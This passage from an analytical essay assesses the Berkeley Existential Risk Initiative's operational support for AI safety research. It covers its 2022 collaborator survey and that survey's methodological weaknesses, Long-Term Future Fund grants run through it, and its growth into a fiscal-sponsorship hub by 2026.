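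The argument depends on university research on existential risk being worth speeding up. Adam Gleave, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, made a case for this in the fund's grant report *May 2021* (2021), while explaining a grant to a new AI safety lab at Cambridge led by David Krueger. At the time, Gleave thought CHAI was the only university lab with enough researchers in technical AI safety.

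Many doctoral students ended up in labs that worked on unrelated topics. Gleave estimated that graduates of a safety-focused lab would save six months to a year of catching up on the literature and clarifying their ideas. Such labs could also recruit students with no ties to effective altruism, which had influenced a large share of the people then working on AI safety.

Gleave wanted to be selective about which academic labs to fund. Most of the best academic AI research came from the top 20 or so universities, and Gleave expected labs elsewhere to attract weaker applicants and have less influence. By that standard, BERI's project at Teesside is harder to justify than its work at Berkeley, Oxford or Cambridge.

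### The survey of January 2022

The most direct evidence about BERI's help comes from an anonymous survey it sent in January 2022 to 58 people who had received it. BERI had helped 47 of them in 2021, and it included some others because they had worked with BERI especially closely in earlier years. Just under half (28 people) replied.

BERI asked each person to estimate what share of their BERI-supported projects fell into each of three groups.

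| Projects that… | Average answer | Number of replies |
|---|---|---|
| would probably not have happened without BERI | 35% | 28 |
| would have happened, but more slowly or with more of the respondent's time or effort | 54% | 28 |
| became slower or more difficult because of BERI | 1% | 23 |

The first two averages add up to 89%, which implies that BERI made little difference to the other 11% or so. The 1% comes from a single respondent, who reported that BERI had hindered 20% of their projects. The other 22 people who answered that question reported none, and five skipped it.

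Respondents credited BERI with saving time or effort more often than with making a project possible. BERI did not ask how much time it had saved, but a rule of thumb that Gleave used for the Long-Term Future Fund gives some idea of how much would justify the funding. Gleave would gladly pay $50 for an extra hour of a typical junior AI safety researcher's time, would just about pay $100, and leaned against paying $200.

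If an hour of research time is worth $100, BERI's core costs for 2021 were equivalent to 1,800 hours of research, or about one working week (38 hours) for each of the 47 people it had helped. BERI could plausibly save that much time for a researcher who needed to hire an engineer, but probably not for one who needed a software subscription. The calculation excludes BERI's spending on the engineers and software themselves, which has to be justified by their value to the research.

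BERI acknowledged a weakness in its averages, which gave every respondent equal weight regardless of how many projects each had. If one person would have lost two of 20 projects without BERI (10%) and another would have lost one of two (50%), the average would be 30%, even though only three of the 22 projects (about 14%) depended on BERI. The average could also be too low if the people with the most projects relied on BERI the most.

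The missing replies could also change the result. If the 30 people who did not answer had no projects that depended on BERI, the average for all 58 would fall from 35% to about 17%. That is the most pessimistic assumption, and the true figure is probably higher. People who found BERI useful may have been more likely to reply, but some busy researchers who relied on it could also have ignored the survey.

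The collaborators who replied had to guess what they would have done without BERI. They might have found another way to do the work after a few weeks, or dropped the project and done something equally useful. They also had little reason to be harsh about a free service they hoped to keep using. The replies were anonymous, which made criticism easier but means nobody can tell how many of the 14 collaborations they represent.

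BERI often supplied money along with its help, so the 35% mixes the effect of the funding with the effect of BERI's administration. If a donor paid for an engineer through BERI, the researcher could truthfully answer that the project would not have happened without BERI, even though the university might have hired the same engineer with the same money. The 54% is better evidence for BERI's claim about administrative delay, because those projects could have gone ahead without BERI, and BERI made them quicker or easier.

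### Praise and complaints

BERI published ten answers to the question of what people liked, and six mentioned its speed or responsiveness. One person described its help with processes that were "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". Another doubted that they could have set up their organization without BERI, and credited it with solving some difficult operational problems. Others liked BERI's willingness to support experiments, how little administrative time working with it took, and how easy its niche was to understand.

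Five of the ten comments praised the respondent's contact at BERI. The survey does not name the contact, but many respondents probably meant Bernath, the only full-time member of the core staff in 2021. The results therefore partly reflect one administrator's work, and a larger staff might not do as well.

The section on dislikes had four comments. One person could not think of anything, and another wished there were more of BERI. A third found its advice good about 90% of the time, but sometimes thought in hindsight that following their own intuition would have been better.

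The most substantial complaint came from someone who no longer qualified for BERI's operational support after leaving their organization. They had to move their operations to another one and would have liked BERI to help for longer. BERI's agreements were with research groups and academics, so a person who changed jobs could lose support in the middle of a project.

BERI edited the comments for grammar and removed details that could identify people. It left out one comment that it could not make anonymous.

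### How an outside funder judged BERI's projects

In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, which had provided part of BERI's initial funding in 2017, considered funding several projects that ran through BERI. In the spring it gave $48,000 for two research engineers, Cody Wild and Steven Wang, to continue working with CHAI. It also gave $60,000 for general support of SERI through BERI.

Evan Hubinger, who assessed the CHAI grant for the Long-Term Future Fund, thought highly of the safety researchers CHAI had trained and argued that it would be very unfortunate if they had to spend much of their time on engineering. Hubinger also warned that a bad engineer can be worse than none, because poor code in a shared project makes work for everyone else. The risk was smaller at CHAI, where the engineers worked mostly independently. Gleave, who took no part in the final discussion or vote on the grant, had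 already found the engineers' work helpful.

In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported a $250,000 grant to BERI to pay for the engineer who would build a library of Seldonian algorithms for Philip Thomas, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Hubinger, who also assessed this grant, liked the general approach because it focused on real safety concerns, but was less excited about the existing algorithms.

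Hubinger mainly worried that Thomas had very little experience of hiring and managing research engineers, and might struggle to turn the money into productive work. BERI and Hubinger both gave Thomas some help with this. Faster paperwork would not have solved the problem, and a university's own staff could also have helped with it. BERI could help Thomas choose an engineer, but Thomas would still have to direct the work.

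In both cases the fund was willing to put its own money into a project BERI administered, which is stronger evidence in BERI's favor than praise from people who received its help for free. But Hubinger was mostly judging the researchers and their plans, and made both assessments before the engineers had done the work the grants would pay for. Hubinger also didn't compare BERI with hiring through the university in either assessment.

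### From university service to operational hub

By early 2024 BERI was working with 37 university groups, up from 14 two years earlier. Its revenue rose from about $2.8 million in 2021 to $7.3 million in 2023. Much of the growth came from MATS, whose directors BERI employed, so BERI was now closely involved in running a research program as well as supporting other people's.

MATS later seems to have become a separate organization. Impala, a company that compiles data on grantmakers, lists MATS Research Inc. among BERI's recent grantees and puts BERI's 2024 grants at nearly $2.1 million. Some of that money may have been funds BERI had held for MATS and passed on when the program left.

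BERI also tried to make its progress easier to check. It ended its annual reports for 2020 and 2021 with predictions about the following year, and for 2024 it also published a list of goals, which, unlike predictions, commit the organization to doing something. Public updates then became rarer, and in April 2026 BERI announced its first blog post in nearly two years.

By 2026 BERI called itself the "operational hub" of the existential risk field. It still hoped to solve problems that many groups shared, but its description no longer centered on universities. It now supported "research, policy work, and educational initiatives" through university collaborations and fiscal sponsorship. Its services included financial management, human resources, grant administration and legal compliance.

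Sponsorship could fill the gap that the survey respondent complained about in 2022. A researcher who leaves a university group may still need someone to receive donations and employ staff. Sponsorship also carries more legal responsibility than buying software for a lab.

In April 2026, BERI reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries. That total probably includes sponsored projects, so it is not directly comparable with the 14 university collaborations of 2022. On its homepage, BERI reported supporting more than 150 groups and projects and more than 550 people since its founding. It reported program spending of over $33 million since 2017. BERI had spent about $13 million in total by the end of 2021, so around 60% of the $33 million was spent after that.

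BERI also wrote that it had "exceeded $8.26M in grants in 2025", without specifying whether it had received that money or given it away.

BERI continued its original service alongside the new work. In the same April update, it advertised for an assistant to work ten hours a week for Jaime Fernández Fisac's robotics lab at Princeton. The job was for six months, to be extended if the lab could raise the money.

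A small, fully remote team still ran BERI, and it was looking for a deputy director who would eventually take over. The deputy would handle accounting, cross-border compliance, sponsorship, contractors and direct support for collaborators. BERI estimated that a larger organization would split this work into five or six jobs.
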